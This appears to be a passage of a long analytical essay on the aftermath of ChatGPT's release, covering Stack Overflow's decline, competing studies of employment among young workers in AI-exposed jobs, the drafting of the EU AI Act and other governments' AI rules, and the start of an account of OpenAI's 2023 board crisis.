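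The number of advanced questions fell, however, because the total collapsed. If Python is typical, Stack Overflow received about 17,000 advanced questions a month in 2022 and fewer than 2,000 at the end of 2025. PPC Land puts the total number of questions at 1.34 million in 2022, 789,000 in 2023, 399,000 in 2024 and 109,000 in 2025. There were 1,442 in July 2026, compared with 207,204 in the peak month of March 2014. CNews had counted 808 for October 2026 when it published its report.

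Stack Overflow disputes that it is dying. In a reply quoted in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026), the company points to its products for businesses and AI developers, and to people who visit to check what an AI has told them. It also mentions a survey in which 64% of respondents said they visited less often for simple questions.

No comparable estimate exists for the later years. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues decided not to extend their analysis because good models had become available in Russia and China and had improved at mathematics, so they could no longer use the comparison sites to estimate what would have happened without such models. The fall since 2023 is due to a succession of better chatbots and coding tools from many companies. ChatGPT's release probably determined when the collapse began. If GPT-4 had been the first popular chatbot, Stack Overflow might have kept its users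 for a few more months, but its question count in 2026 would probably be much the same.

Posts on Stack Overflow and Google's product plans therefore show a clear break soon after the release, and the shares of exposed companies probably do too. Nvidia's sales followed within a few quarters. Business use spread gradually, total capital spending rose sharply more than a year later, and most of ChatGPT's users arrived later still. Responses were fast where people could act easily and alone, or where a few managers could order a change. A famous launch does little to speed up business use, because a company that wants to use AI in its accounts department has to find a suitable product, check it, pay for it and persuade its staff to use it.

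## ChatGPT and jobs: whether the decline began earlier

Young Americans in jobs that AI can partly do have fared worse than their peers since late 2022, and many commentators blame ChatGPT. Economists disagree about whether it is to blame, largely because the decline starts at different dates in their data.

### The gap among workers aged 22 to 25

The best-known study is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), first released in August 2025 and last revised a year later. It uses records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers, to follow the same firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026. These firms have between 3.5 and 5 million employees. The study divides occupations into five groups by exposure, meaning how much of the work a language model could speed up. Software developers and customer service staff are highly exposed, while builders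 are not.

Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of jobs and grew by about 10% in the other three. If employment in the exposed jobs had grown as much as in the others, they would have had 110 young workers in June 2026 for every 100 in November 2022. They had 89, about 19% fewer. In July 2025 this gap was 15%.

Older workers show no comparable gap. Across all ages, employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4%, compared with 6% for the whole sample, so there is no sign of mass job losses. The gap among young workers comes from firms hiring fewer of them, because the rate at which they leave their jobs has fallen in both exposed and less exposed occupations.

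The best evidence that AI is involved in the decline comes from data on how people use Anthropic's chatbot Claude. Young workers' employment fell most in occupations where people mainly use Claude to do tasks for them, with no similar decline where they mainly use it for help with their own work. It's hard to see why interest rates or the end of the pandemic would produce this pattern.

The timing is less clear than it looks in the study's main charts, which set employment to 1 in November 2022, so all the lines meet at ChatGPT's release. In a longer sample starting in 2018, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations gained about 13 percentage points on the least exposed fifth by mid-2020, and has since lost about 30. The relative decline therefore began more than two years before ChatGPT. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that by November 2022 the decline had only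 undone the pandemic boom, and that a correction should have stopped there instead of continuing for another 17 points. This is a decent argument that the decline was more than a correction, but it doesn't show that AI caused the rest.

The size of the gap is also uncertain. Comparing occupations with similar shares of college graduates halves the estimate, from 18 points to 9. In the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was about 2 points from 2022 to 2024, compared with 13 in the ADP data, though the two sources agree closely for professional, information and financial services. The researchers call their results descriptive facts, not estimates of AI's effect.

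### Unemployment claims

*AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) uses monthly unemployment insurance records from January 2015 to October 2025. It estimates unemployment risk, the probability that a worker is claiming benefits, for each state and each of 22 broad occupational groups. This risk is usually 20–80% lower in highly AI-exposed occupations than in less exposed ones, but the gap shrank sharply from early 2022 and disappeared in some later quarters. Risk in the most exposed occupations was already rising months before ChatGPT's release and levelled off afterwards, which is the opposite order from what one would expect if ChatGPT had caused the rise.

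The researchers also used Bai and Perron's method to search for break dates in each of five exposure groups, requiring at least twelve months between breaks. All five groups have breaks in April 2020, April 2021 and April 2022. Only the three most exposed groups have another break between April and June 2023. A break at about that time and in those groups would be expected if ChatGPT had caused job losses, but Frank and colleagues report that risk flattened or fell afterward rather than rising.

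Because breaks must be at least twelve months apart, the test could not have found breaks in both April and November 2022. The results are good evidence that something changed in the spring, but they don't rule out a second change when ChatGPT was released in November.

### Whether interest rates explain the timing

The obvious candidate for the spring of 2022 is the Federal Reserve, which began raising interest rates that March and did so faster than at any time in four decades. Higher rates make it more expensive for firms to expand, so they hire less. To test this, Frank and colleagues fitted several regressions. Leaving out the controls for state and season and some further interactions, the model is:

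log₁₀(risk) = *a* + *bE* + *cF* + *dEF* + *gP* + *hEP*

- *E* is an occupation's exposure to AI, from 0 to 1.
- *F* is the Federal Reserve's main interest rate, in per cent.
- *P* equals 1 from December 2022 onwards and 0 before.
- *d* allows interest rates to matter more, or less, in exposed occupations.
- *h* is the extra change in exposed occupations after ChatGPT's release.

When the researchers leave out *dEF*, their estimate of *h* is 0.261 and highly significant. Since 10^0.261 is about 1.82, unemployment risk in a fully exposed occupation seems to have risen by 82% relative to an unexposed one. In the full model, which includes *dEF*, the estimate of *h* is −0.110 and not significant. The terms for a special effect on exposed occupations after the release explain almost none of the variation in risk in this model.

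A regression can't reliably separate the effects of interest rates and AI on the rise, because high rates and the period after ChatGPT's release cover almost the same months. Before the release, the interest rate had been above 3% in only two months, October and November 2022. Frank and colleagues make this point too, and it is their main reason for calling the launch a "faulty natural experiment". Their claim is about timing, and they list other possible causes that were also at work before November 2022, such as a correction after technology firms hired too many people during the pandemic, and a tax change that made software developers more expensive to employ.

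Unemployment claims miss people who never got a first job, so the researchers also studied more than ten million LinkedIn profiles. The graduating classes of 2021 and 2022 took a smaller share of the jobs most exposed to AI than earlier classes had at the same stage, and the shortfall began months before ChatGPT's release. Recent graduates also got fewer of the best-paid jobs generally, which suggests that AI was not the only reason the job market for graduates was poor.

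### Vacancies and hires

Job adverts should respond to a change in firms' plans sooner than employment. In *Looking for the Ladder*, Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026) examined 238 million American job adverts from September 2019 to August 2025. Adverts for the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI peaked in March and April 2022 and fell sharply for the rest of the year. Adverts for junior and senior positions fell roughly in parallel, whereas junior ones would be expected to fall faster if AI was replacing beginners. Both economists work for Google, which has an interest in a reassuring answer, but other researchers can check the dates. Frank and colleagues cite a New York Fed analysis that finds the same early decline, though it uses data from the same data provider.

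Iscenko and Curto Millet also argue that ChatGPT couldn't have reduced employment so quickly. Almost half of the fall in the number of young software engineers and customer service workers had happened by June 2023. Firms would have had to decide within about six months that an unreliable new chatbot could replace junior staff, and then reorganise their work around it. At the end of 2023, fewer than 6% of large companies said they were using AI to produce goods or services.

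An employer might stop hiring because it expects AI to do the work later, but there is a little evidence against this. Frank and colleagues describe an experiment in which employers who saw evidence of what AI could do raised their estimates of how much white-collar work it could automate, but didn't change their hiring plans accordingly.

The best evidence for a break at ChatGPT's release comes from *You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026), a Census Bureau working paper that uses administrative records linking workers to employers. In the industries and states most exposed to AI, hires of 22- to 24-year-olds dropped immediately after the release and stayed low. Employment in this age group fell by 12% there over ten quarters but held steady in less exposed industries. Tucker also compared young workers with older ones in the same industries, which should remove the effect of most industry-wide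 shocks, and still found a sudden drop in some measures of hiring.

However, one of Tucker's methods also shows shifts around the start of the pandemic, long before ChatGPT. Because the data are quarterly and OpenAI released ChatGPT two months into a quarter, a drop around then could have begun in October 2022 or in January 2023. Tucker estimates that unexpected changes in interest rates might explain up to one-quarter of the relative fall in young people's employment, but finds no evidence that they explain the sudden drop in hires.

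### The Stanford reply

Brynjolfsson and his Stanford co-authors answered the interest-rate argument in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (February 2026), using estimates by Zens, Böck and Zörner (2020) of how strongly employment in each occupation responds to interest rates. On average, the jobs most exposed to AI are less sensitive to rates. Construction, for example, is very sensitive to rates but barely exposed to AI. In the August revision, controlling for this sensitivity changes the estimated gap between the most and least exposed fifths from 17.9 points to 17.8.

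Iscenko and Curto Millet cite the same 2020 study for the opposite conclusion, because it found that rate rises hit workers with easily automated tasks especially hard. But a task that was easy to automate before 2020 isn't necessarily one that a language model can do. The Stanford control also has a weakness, which the August revision acknowledges. It relies on data from before 2020 and mainly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may miss how the 2022 rate rises affected office work. Neither side has a very good measure of how interest rates affected exposed occupations.

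The reply concedes more on timing. The researchers ran a stricter regression that compares exposed and less exposed young workers within the same firm:

log(expected employment) = *α* + *β* + *γ*

Here *α* is a constant for each exposure group in each firm, and *β* is a separate effect for each firm in each month. If a firm cuts all its hiring because borrowing has become expensive, *β* accounts for the cut. *γ* is the remaining change in exposed jobs relative to the least exposed jobs in the same firm. With *β* included, the decline becomes notable only in 2024. Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that things other than AI probably caused at least part of the earlier declines.

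The within-firm estimate was about 16% in the autumn of 2025 but has since weakened. The August revision, which uses an improved method of assigning workers to occupations, puts the decline by June 2026 at only about 7% for the most exposed fifth and 10% for the next. The headline figure of 19% isn't comparable with the 16% because it comes from the simple comparison without controls. On that simple comparison, the gap widened from 15% to 19%.

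### Why the studies disagree

| Study | What it counts | Workers | When the change begins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iscenko and Curto Millet | job adverts | all levels of seniority | spring 2022 |
| Frank and colleagues | unemployment claims | all who can claim | early 2022 |
| Tucker | hires and employment | aged 22–24 | at the release, with some earlier shifts |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | employment | aged 22–25 | after November 2022, or in 2024 within firms |

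Some of the disagreement disappears once we distinguish employment from hiring. Employment can keep growing after hiring peaks, because it falls only when departures exceed hires. Suppose 30 young people leave an occupation every month, and hiring peaks at 40 in April and then falls by 2 a month. Employment grows until September, when hires have fallen to 30, and starts to shrink in October, six months after hiring peaked, even if nothing new happens that autumn. A peak in job adverts in the spring of 2022 is therefore compatible with a decline in employment from the end of the year.

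This can't reconcile the job adverts with Tucker's results, because Tucker counts hires directly. Perhaps firms had so many unfilled vacancies in early 2022 that they could advertise less for months before hiring fewer people. The results may also differ because Tucker measures the exposure of industries, whereas the other studies measure the exposure of occupations.

The choice of age group matters for a similar reason. Iscenko and Curto Millet imagine a profession with equal numbers of workers at every age that hires and dismisses nobody for a year. The group aged 22 to 25 loses a quarter of its members, because the 25-year-olds turn 26 and no 22-year-olds replace them. The older groups stay the same size, since younger colleagues move up into them. A general hiring freeze can therefore look like a decline specific to young workers. This can't fully explain the gap between age groups, because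 Brynjolfsson and colleagues find a similar one in jobs that don't require a degree, where firms can recruit people before they turn 22.

The same arithmetic applies to the widening gap. Suppose the yearly intake of 22-year-olds falls by 20% in 2023 and then stays at the lower level. The group aged 22 to 25 is 5% smaller after one year, 10% after two, 15% after three and 20% after four, when it stops shrinking. The gap could therefore have widened until 2026 even if hiring hadn't worsened since 2023. Brynjolfsson and colleagues count the continued widening as evidence that interest rates aren't the cause, since rates peaked long ago. This delayed effect weakens that evidence, although someone who blames interest rates still has to explain why hiring of young people stayed low after rates came down. If the gap is still growing well after 2027, hiring has probably worsened again, and AI would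 be a more plausible cause.

If AI mainly stops firms from hiring beginners, unemployment claims will barely rise, because few of those beginners will qualify for benefits. The flat claims after 2022 are good evidence against large-scale dismissals in exposed occupations, but much weaker evidence about how graduates looking for a first job have fared.

### What this means for the release as a turning point

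The job adverts and unemployment claims suggest that exposed occupations had departed from their earlier trend by the spring of 2022, so ChatGPT can't have started their decline. Tucker's results are the main reason to think the release added to the decline for young workers. If the within-firm estimates are right, the part of the decline that looks most like an effect of AI began more than a year after the release, when firms could choose from many better products. AI might well be reducing entry-level hiring even though ChatGPT's release wasn't a turning point for employment. This seems the most likely reading of the present evidence, though the release may have had a modest early effect on hiring.

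Freelance work is the clearest example of a quick response to ChatGPT, probably because a client can replace a freelancer without reorganising a company. Bengio and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a study of one online platform where, four months after ChatGPT's release, writing jobs had fallen by 2% and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2%. The report also cites national studies from Denmark and the United States that find no discernible effect of AI on total employment.

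## ChatGPT and AI law: what was already in motion

Governments announced many AI measures in the year after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. Laws take years to write, and officials had finished or nearly finished several of these before the release, although commentators often credit ChatGPT with all of them. Most drafts are dated, so we can compare what governments had already planned with what they eventually adopted.

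| Measure | Work began | Result |
|---|---|---|
| **Under way and little changed** | | |
| US Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights | October 2021 | 4 October 2022 |
| China's deep synthesis rules | draft in January 2022 | 25 November 2022, in force 10 January 2023 |
| US NIST risk management framework | January 2021 | 26 January 2023 |
| **Under way and redirected** | | |
| EU AI Act | proposal on 21 April 2021 | deal on 8 December 2023, in force 1 August 2024 |
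| US state AI bills | 2019 or earlier | nearly 700 bills in 2024 |
| **Begun afterwards** | | |
| Italy's restriction of ChatGPT | early 2023 | 30 March 2023 |
| China's generative AI measures | draft on 11 April 2023 | in force 15 August 2023 |
| US executive order on AI | 2023 | 30 October 2023 |
| British safety summit and institute | spring 2023 | 1–2 November 2023 |

American limits on chip exports to China also predate ChatGPT, by about eight weeks.

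### The EU AI Act before ChatGPT

The AI Act is the EU's general law on AI. The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed it in April 2021. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents national governments, then each wrote their own version, and the three bodies negotiated a final text in meetings called trilogues.

The proposal regulated AI by use. It banned a few uses, set strict requirements for high-risk ones such as screening job applicants, and left most others alone. General-purpose AI, the EU's term for models that can serve many uses, doesn't fit this system well, because the same model might both summarise novels and rank job applicants. If the law covers only the firm that sells a recruitment tool built on it, that firm is responsible for flaws in a model it didn't train and probably can't inspect.

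People noticed this gap almost immediately. The Commission's public consultation closed on 6 August 2021 with 304 responses, according to JD Supra, a legal news site. One was the *FLI Position Paper on the EU AI Act* (2021) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns about the risks of powerful technologies. It used GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT's model, as an example of bias because the model often linked Muslims to violence. Belgium (2021) also pointed out, in its comments to the other governments, that people can repurpose AI systems for various uses.

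The Council's first response was to exempt general-purpose AI. Slovenia, then chairing the Council's meetings, circulated a new draft on 29 November 2021, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021). The draft added Article 52a, under which selling or using a general-purpose system would not by itself trigger any of the Act's requirements. Brussels Privacy Hub's *How the EU Council is rewriting the AI Act* also interpreted the draft as excluding all such systems.

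France took over the chair in January 2022 and reversed this. According to Open Future's *French presidency proposal to include GPAI in scope* (2022), the French text of 13 May deleted Article 52a and added three articles on general-purpose systems that customers might use for high-risk purposes. That same month, the Future of Life Institute's *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022) argued for including such systems. BSA's *A Balanced Approach to General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act*, a joint paper by software and business associations, called the French proposal "a fundamental departure from its original objective" and warned that it would hold back AI in Europe. Lobbyists therefore already disagreed about whether to regulate general-purpose AI half a year before ChatGPT was released.

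The Czech government chaired the Council next and negotiated a compromise. National ambassadors approved it unanimously on 18 November 2022 and sent it to ministers without changes, according to the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022). Ministers adopted it on 6 December, six days after ChatGPT's release, but the ambassadors had settled the text twelve days before the release.

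### What was new in the final chapter

The Council's position put general-purpose AI in Articles 4a to 4c. If a system could serve a high-risk use, its provider would have to meet the Act's high-risk requirements, such as those on risk management, data quality and human oversight. These requirements would apply only once the Commission had adapted them in a separate legal act, which it would do within 18 months of the law's entry into force, after consulting and assessing the likely impact. Article 4c also let a provider avoid these obligations by excluding every high-risk use in its instructions, as long as it did so in good faith and had no sufficient reason to expect misuse.

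Parliament had planned a committee vote for the first quarter of 2023 but adopted its position only on 14 June. The position added Article 28b on foundation models, which are large models that developers can adapt to many tasks. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) describes this as the first draft to take full account of recent developments in general-purpose AI. Parliament wrote the requirements into the law itself, and they would apply to a model before anyone built it into a product.

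General-purpose AI became one of the most controversial subjects in the trilogues. France, Germany and Italy wanted companies to follow codes of conduct instead of binding rules on models. France had proposed the first binding rules on these models in 2022, but by late 2023 it had a promising model developer, Mistral, founded that April. ChatGPT's success encouraged investors to fund European competitors, so it may have strengthened opposition to the rules as well as support for them.

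The negotiators reached a deal on 8 December 2023 after a session that Gstrein and colleagues put at 36 hours. The result differs from the Council's text of the year before in several ways:

| | Council position, late 2022 | Final Act |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | general-purpose systems with possible high-risk uses | general-purpose models, whatever their later use |
| Basic duties | high-risk requirements, in adapted form | technical documents, information for developers who build on the model, a copyright policy, a summary of training data |
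| Who fills in the details | the Commission, in a later legal act | the law, plus a voluntary code of practice |
| Exemptions | providers that exclude all high-risk uses | lighter duties for most open-source models |
| Most capable models | no special rules | evaluation, adversarial testing, incident reports, cybersecurity |
| Enforcement | mainly national authorities | the Commission's AI Office |

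The final chapter is less strict than the Council's text in at least one respect. The Council's text could have required human oversight and risk management from providers whose models are capable of high-risk uses, whereas the final Act mainly requires ordinary providers to supply documents. But the Council's version had a large loophole. OpenAI could have written a clause forbidding high-risk uses of ChatGPT, and regulators would then have had to argue about whether OpenAI meant it.

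The special rules for the most capable models are the most novel part, and GPT-4 seems to have influenced them more than the original ChatGPT did. They apply to models capable enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The Act presumes this risk when training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single calculations such as a multiplication). Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ and the model behind the first ChatGPT roughly a tenth as much. The negotiators still hadn't agreed on the threshold in the last weeks. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a draft of 28 November, set it at 10²⁶, which would have excluded GPT-4 on this criterion.

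### Whether ChatGPT broke the AI Act

Critics of the EU often claim that ChatGPT caught negotiators unprepared and made the AI Act obsolete before it was finished. Risto Uuk (2026) replies in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* that people had identified the problem in 2021 and that governments had agreed on obligations by late 2022. He argues that ChatGPT made the problem "politically impossible to ignore" and that the institutions responded sensibly by revising the law.

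Uuk helped to shape these rules, so he isn't a neutral observer. He heads European policy and research at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigned for them from 2021 onwards. The institute's May 2022 paper names him as its contact, and Brakel and Uuk (2023), in *FLI Position Paper*, pressed for a strong Act as the trilogues began. He also presents the process a little too favourably in his history. He calls the Slovenian draft the earliest hint that general-purpose AI might need its own treatment, but doesn't mention that the treatment was an exemption.

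Still, the Council's own documents confirm the dates he relies on and strengthen his case. He places the Council's position at about the time ChatGPT was becoming popular, but the ambassadors had approved the text before ChatGPT was released to the public. The claim that nobody had thought about general-purpose AI is false.

A weaker version of the critics' claim holds up. Gstrein and colleagues write that the popularity of ChatGPT and similar systems surprised EU legislators in 2023, which is consistent with Uuk's account. Officials can know about a kind of technology, and even have a draft article on it, without expecting 100 million people to use it within months. The Council had planned to postpone the details and let providers opt out. It's hard to imagine Parliament replacing that plan with a full chapter and a new enforcement body if chatbots had remained a specialist interest.

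If ChatGPT had not been released, the effect on the EU's AI Act would have depended on when in 2023 a similar chatbot appeared. If one had arrived in March along with GPT-4, Parliament would still have had time to react. If it had arrived in December, the negotiators might already have agreed on something close to the Council's Article 4b, and the EU would then have had to amend a law it had just passed. Because the EU does amend its laws, even this would probably have meant a delay of a few years rather than a permanent gap.

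ChatGPT's release was therefore not a turning point in whether the EU would regulate general-purpose AI. It is much more likely to have changed how the EU did so, because the rules' shift in focus from systems to models and the introduction of central enforcement both came after it. GPT-4 and the warnings about AI in spring 2023 also contributed to these changes.

### China's two sets of rules

China issued its Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services on 25 November 2022, five days before ChatGPT's release. "Deep synthesis" means technology that generates or edits text, images, sound or video. Among other duties, providers must label synthetic content that might mislead people. Regulators had published a draft in January 2022, mainly with deepfakes in mind, but the final definition also covers text generation and question-answering systems, so the rules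 applied to chatbots from the start.

In April 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the main internet regulator, published draft measures on generative AI. The final version was issued in July and took effect on 15 August, 258 days after ChatGPT's release. The measures cover matters that the earlier rules had barely touched, such as the legality of training data. They apply only to services for the public, so companies can develop models internally without following them.

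China's generative AI measures rely on its older rules. They require providers to label images and videos according to the deep synthesis rules, and they use a registration system for algorithms that China introduced in March 2022. *"The Chicken Or The Egg" Of AI Regulation* (Neuillé, 2025) therefore seems to overstate the change when it presents this as a striking case of obsolescence, in which China had to replace its rules, and even its terminology, within a year. The Chinese government could probably act so quickly because it had spent two years writing related rules and needed only to extend them.

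Without ChatGPT, China probably wouldn't have published measures specifically on generative AI in April 2023. Chinese companies were hurrying to release rivals by then, with Baidu presenting its chatbot Ernie in March, and regulators wanted rules in place before the public got access. But regulators had already covered deepfakes and recommendation algorithms, and would very likely have come to chatbots soon afterwards even without ChatGPT.

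### The United States and Britain

Two American documents show what AI policy looked like before ChatGPT's release. The White House published its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights in October 2022. Its five non-binding principles include protection from algorithmic discrimination and a right to reach a human being. The AI risk framework from NIST, the federal agency for technical standards, appeared in January 2023, but Congress had ordered it two years earlier and NIST had circulated full drafts in March and August 2022. It gives organisations a voluntary procedure for finding and reducing the risks of their AI systems. NIST dealt with generative AI in a companion document in July 2024, which is further evidence that ChatGPT had little influence on the original framework.

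State legislatures had also been passing AI laws for years, though mostly narrow ones. Illinois adopted a law in 2019 on employers who use AI to analyse video interviews, and Colorado adopted one in 2021 on insurers' algorithms. Neuillé reports that state lawmakers introduced nearly 700 AI bills in 2024. The usual counts are well below 100 for 2022 and below 200 for 2023, so most of the growth came in the second year after ChatGPT. This could have been a delayed response to ChatGPT, since many state legislatures sit for only a few months at the start of the year and had little time to prepare bills for early 2023. It could equally have been a response to what happened during 2023.

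President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 was new in substance. It used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to make companies report safety tests when they trained models with more than 10²⁶ operations. This part of the order addressed what very capable models might enable, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, whereas the Blueprint had addressed the harms of automated decisions, such as unfair refusals of loans.

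Britain made a similar change. In July 2022 the government had proposed to leave AI to existing regulators instead of writing a new law, and its March 2023 white paper kept to that plan. Over the next few months, the government set up a £100 million taskforce on foundation models and announced an international AI safety summit, which it held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. The EU and 28 countries, including China and the United States, signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests models for dangerous abilities.

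It's hard to separate ChatGPT's effect on these last measures from other influences. In March 2023, OpenAI released GPT-4, and the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training more powerful systems. In May, hundreds of researchers and executives signed a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Some of these events were partly reactions to ChatGPT, so treating them as separate causes would understate its influence. But ChatGPT alone, a free chatbot that often got its facts wrong, wasn't an obvious reason to test models for help with bioweapons. My best guess is that ChatGPT first got ministers' attention, and GPT-4 and the warnings then determined what they worried about.

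### Counting speeches and rules

In *When Politicians Talk AI*, Suter, Ma and colleagues (2025) studied debates from 2014 to 2024 in the US Congress, the European Parliament and the parliaments of Singapore and Switzerland. Using automated text analysis and close reading, they found that discussion of AI, mostly about ethics and regulation, rose steeply in all four after ChatGPT's release. Concerns differed by country. For example, American politicians emphasised defence, while Singaporean politicians linked AI to innovation and the workforce.

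A rise across four quite different legislatures is good evidence of a common cause, and ChatGPT is the obvious candidate. But attention to AI was already growing. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) found that mentions of AI and machine learning were still rising in the US Congress and the British Parliament in 2020, although they fell in Canada. A simple before-and-after comparison would therefore overstate ChatGPT's effect.

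The rise also continued for years. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026), a study of 33 parliaments, found that AI's share of substantive speech grew from 1.06% in 2023 to 1.70% in 2026. The share of AI debate about work grew from 18.0% to 33.8%. A single launch would more likely produce a jump that levels off or fades, so politicians were presumably also responding to later products and worries.

Counts of regulation are much rougher. One blogger coded AI-related regulatory events by hand for 2015 to 2025 and found that they rose from 0.15 a month before ChatGPT's release to 1.00 a month afterwards. Once the blogger's analysis included Google search interest, the volume of news coverage didn't help predict regulation. The tests couldn't establish whether public attention led to regulation or whether attention, technology and laws were all rising together.

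Even the sevenfold increase is weaker evidence than it looks. It compares two averages, and any series that grows throughout will have a higher average in its last three years than in the eight years before. If regulatory events had doubled about every 20 months from January 2015 to December 2025, with no break, the average after November 2022 would still be nearly seven times the average before it. The real series may well have a sharp break, but only the monthly data can show it. The count before ChatGPT is also small, only about 14 events in nearly eight years (0.15 a month), so a few different decisions about what to include could change the ratio considerably.

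### ChatGPT as a focusing event

The political scientist John Kingdon offered a theory in 1984 of why governments suddenly take up some issues and ignore others. Schiff (2023), in *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, summarises it as three partly independent streams:

- In the problem stream, people come to see some condition as a problem that needs action.
- In the policy stream, specialists develop and refine possible solutions, often out of public view.
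- In the politics stream, public opinion, interest groups and changes of government make politicians more or less receptive.

An issue gets onto the agenda when committed advocates join the streams, and they may have only a short time to do it. A focusing event is a sudden event, such as a plane crash, that draws attention to a problem. Kingdon thought such events rarely put an issue on the agenda by themselves. They usually need something to build on, such as an existing sense that there is a problem.

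If ChatGPT was a focusing event, attention should have jumped soon after its release, and new rules should have followed mainly where people already had a legal power or a proposal ready. The parliamentary debates fit the first prediction, and the order in which governments acted fits the second fairly well. Italy's data protection authority acted 120 days after the release, because EU privacy law already let it restrict a service that mishandled personal data. China published its draft after 132 days and built on its existing rules for algorithms. The US executive order took 334 days and relied on a Korean War-era emergency power. The EU took 373 days to reach a deal, and its rules on models began to apply only two years and eight months after the release. The EU would surely have taken longer without its earlier drafts.

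Congress is the most informative comparison. Discussion of AI surged there too, senators held well-publicised hearings, and members introduced many bills, but Congress passed no general AI law in the three years after ChatGPT's release. The release had a large effect on legislation in Brussels but hardly any in Washington, which suggests that the state of the policy and politics streams mattered more than the event.

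The fit isn't perfect. Focusing events are usually disasters, and ChatGPT was a popular product. In the blogger's data, news coverage of AI was most positive during the period when regulation grew fastest. Politicians also weren't always the ones who joined the streams. *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) analysed opinion pieces in leading Swedish newspapers and found, in preliminary results, that academics were leading the debate while politicians were relatively quiet.

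It's also easy to find a focusing event after a law has passed, because there is nearly always some dramatic event in the preceding year. Schiff's study helps because it covers documents from before ChatGPT. In 63 strategic documents on AI that the US government published between 2016 and 2020, he found little reference to events that highlighted ethical or social harms. Most of the events and statistics were about economic benefits or competition with other countries. So American officials had plenty of material on AI before 2022, but mostly for promoting it, which may partly explain why attention didn't lead to binding rules in the US.

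### What governments have since delayed, repealed or enforced

President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office and the day DeepSeek released R1. The order had lasted less than fifteen months. NIST's voluntary framework, which Congress had ordered before ChatGPT's release, remained in place. Presidents can quickly issue executive orders, or revoke a predecessor's, because neither requires a vote.

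Britain's institute still exists, although the government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The summits continued with less emphasis on safety, and France called the one it hosted that same month the AI Action Summit. China's generative AI measures remain in force, and more than 300 services had registered under them by early 2025.

The EU has mainly delayed the part of the Act that predates ChatGPT. The requirements for high-risk uses, the core of the 2021 proposal, were due to start applying in August 2026. An amending law, the digital omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026. It postpones these requirements to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to the *National Law Review*'s *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The law also bans AI systems that produce sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material. Negotiators had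 agreed on these bans by April, according to the Council of the EU's negotiating mandate (2026).

The chapter on general-purpose models, by contrast, has applied since 2 August 2025. The Commission couldn't enforce it until 2 August 2026, when it gained the power to demand information, evaluate models, order a model's removal from the market and fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover. Uuk counts more than twenty signatories to the code of practice, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic. Meta refused to sign, and xAI accepted only the code's chapter on safety and security. Models on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply with the law.

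## The OpenAI board crisis: how five days were decided

Four OpenAI directors dismissed Sam Altman on Friday 17 November 2023, and by the following Wednesday they had agreed to take him back. A few people made most of the important decisions in the crisis, whereas millions of users and dozens of governments shaped the consequences of ChatGPT's release. Several of those few people have since described their decisions under oath.

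### A charity in charge of a company

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most work at least as well as people, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary to raise capital, but the nonprofit's board still governed the whole organisation. In its announcement of the dismissal, OpenAI (2023) pointed out that most directors were independent and that the independent directors held no equity.

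Nonprofits have no owners, so investors could not vote as shareholders to replace the directors. This was partly intentional. Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur who joined the board in 2018, testified that she had understood OpenAI to be "structured to resist pressure from investors". The board's right to dismiss Altman was fairly ordinary. David Schizer, a law professor whom Elon Musk's lawyers hired as an expert witness, testified that choosing and evaluating the chief executive is a particularly important part of a nonprofit board's job.

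OpenAI depended on its employees and Microsoft, neither of which the board controlled. It had about 770 employees, many of whom could easily find jobs elsewhere. Microsoft, which had no seat on the board, had committed $13 billion in total and supplied custom-built supercomputers and cloud computing. According to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman Day 9* (2026), Microsoft received a licence to sell products based on OpenAI's technology, a share of profits and the right to take part in "major decisions" that affected commercialisation.

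### The year before the vote

The most detailed account of how the dismissal came about is from Ilya Sutskever, who was OpenAI's chief scientist and one of its directors at the time. In the partial *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, sworn pretrial testimony from 1 October 2025, he says he had considered removing Altman for at least a year. He rejects the word "planning" because removal hadn't been feasible, and says he was waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam".

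In 2023, three directors left OpenAI's board for various reasons, shrinking it from nine members to six. The four who later voted against Altman would have been one short of a majority on the old board.

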